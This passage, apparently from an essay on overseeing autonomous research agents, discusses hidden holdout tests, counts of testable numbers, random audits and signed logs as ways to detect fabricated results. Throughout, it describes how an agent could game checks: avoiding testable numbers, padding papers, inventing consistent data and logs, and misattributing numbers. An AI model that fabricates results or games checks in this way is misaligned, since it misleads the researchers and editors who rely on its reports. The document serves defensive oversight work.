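Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used this approach on another task. They asked an agent to write difficult problems for AI models and revise them over ten rounds, using two models' scores as feedback. To check whether the problems were hard only for those two models, the researchers also tested every version on a third model and hid its results from the agent. On one set of problems, written with detailed human guidance, the two models scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100 and the third scored 39.1, so the problems were not hard only for the models that had provided feedback. A stronger model,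 whose results the agent also never saw, scored 65.9.

For research papers, hiding GRIM while rewarding statcheck would achieve little, because simulated data pass both. A hidden comparison of correlations or variances with unpublished genuine data would be more useful, since the agent couldn't look up the right values. The developer must also avoid using the hidden results to choose between versions of the agent. Each such choice favours versions that happen to pass, so the hidden test gradually becomes part of the training.

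### Counting the numbers that can be tested

Suppose one paper reports 40 results, of which 36 are testable and 35 pass. Another also reports 40, but only four are testable and all four pass. A reward based on the share of testable results that pass would be higher for the second paper (100% against 97%), although readers can check far fewer of its results.

The developer should track how many numbers remain testable during training. If that count falls while the pass rate rises, the agent may be avoiding the tests. Similarly, some of the drop in errors at journals that adopted statcheck could come from results that the program no longer reads.

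A good rule is to specify the required numbers, such as the full confusion matrix for every model, before the experiment starts and to treat a missing one as a failure. Penalising every untestable number would be a mistake, because honest papers need to report losses, training times and AUCs, and because the penalty could lead agents to pad their papers with trivial numbers that are easy to test.

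The same problem arises when a checker has the agent's files. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built to trace numbers to their sources certified only 23% of the claims they evaluated. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified claims, but they could also trace most of the claims that the program had not certified, so treating those as false would reject many honest results. A looser check that accepts any number found somewhere in the files let through 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. An agent rewarded for passing that check would have little reason to attach each number to the right experiment.

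### Comparing the results with outside evidence

The fake cornea trial reported a difference between two operations, but a real trial had already compared them and found no such difference. An editor who knew of the real trial would have had good reason to question the fake one, even if its data had passed every forensic check.

Outside evidence works because it tests whether a result is true, whereas an agent can report internally consistent numbers without running any experiment. But the most novel research has the least outside evidence to compare against, and a surprising result may be correct. Rewarding an agent for agreeing with earlier studies would also be risky, because it could report what those studies found without doing the work, and it would learn to hide real disagreements.

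New evidence avoids this problem. For a computer experiment, an editor can have someone else rerun the code on test items the agent has never seen. This costs more than a consistency test but much less than repeating a clinical trial.

### Random requests for data

Schnell observes that a detector working only from a finished text cannot ask follow-up questions. Asking for more evidence changes what can be judged, which can raise the limit on detection. He is writing about student essays, but requesting raw logs does the same for a research paper.

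*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested auditors on papers with hidden flaws such as data leakage and selective reporting. The auditors performed close to chance when they had only the paper, and much better when they also had logs and code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, give the accuracies as 53.7% and 81.5%. If half the papers were flawed, the gap between sensitivity and false positive rate would have been about 7 points with the paper alone and 63 points with logs and code.

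An editor need not inspect every paper, as long as the agent cannot predict which ones will be chosen. If the editor audits a random share a of papers, honesty pays when

a × (sensitivity − false positive rate) × loss > cost saved

where the loss is what an agent forfeits if it fails the audit. Take a gap of 63 points and a saved cost of 0.2, as in the earlier example. If a failed audit costs the agent only the 1 point for that paper, the editor must audit about 32% of papers. If it costs 5 points, about 6% is enough. Heavier penalties make audits cheaper, but they also do more harm to honest agents that fail by mistake.

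In Liu and colleagues' model, researchers choose between exploratory work and work designed mainly to get accepted. The second kind is easier to produce, which the model counts as a 0.1-point advantage. Superficial reviewers accept it 65% of the time and exploratory work 45% of the time, while careful reviewers do the reverse. If an editor carefully audits a share a of papers and the rest are reviewed superficially, work designed for acceptance has a total advantage of 0.3 − 0.4a points. The editor must therefore audit more than 75% of papers to make exploratory work the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, and the model concerns research quality broadly rather than fabrication specifically.

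Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated competition between laboratories, in which those that published more were more likely to produce new laboratories like themselves. Without audits, only 0.2% of the simulations avoided a spiral towards the highest possible rate of false findings. They were more optimistic about the cost of audits than Liu and colleagues. In their simulation, an audit could remove a whole laboratory and prompt related laboratories to put in more effort, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model it determines the outcome for only one paper.

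An editor can also choose at random which numbers within a paper to request logs for. Suppose an agent has invented ten of the 50 numbers in its paper. If the editor requests the logs behind three numbers, the chance of picking at least one invented number is about 50%. With ten requests, it is 92%. The agent can't prepare by keeping good records for only a few headline results.

All of this assumes that the logs are genuine. An agent might be able to invent the raw data as well, since four invented data sets passed as authentic in Taloni and colleagues' study. The records therefore need to come from a system the agent cannot edit, as with the signed record Keita and Homan propose. Schnell notes that even a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that releasing the files does not by itself reveal data leakage or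 tuning that the agent never reported. An editor would still need a record of every run, including those the paper leaves out, and someone to read the code.
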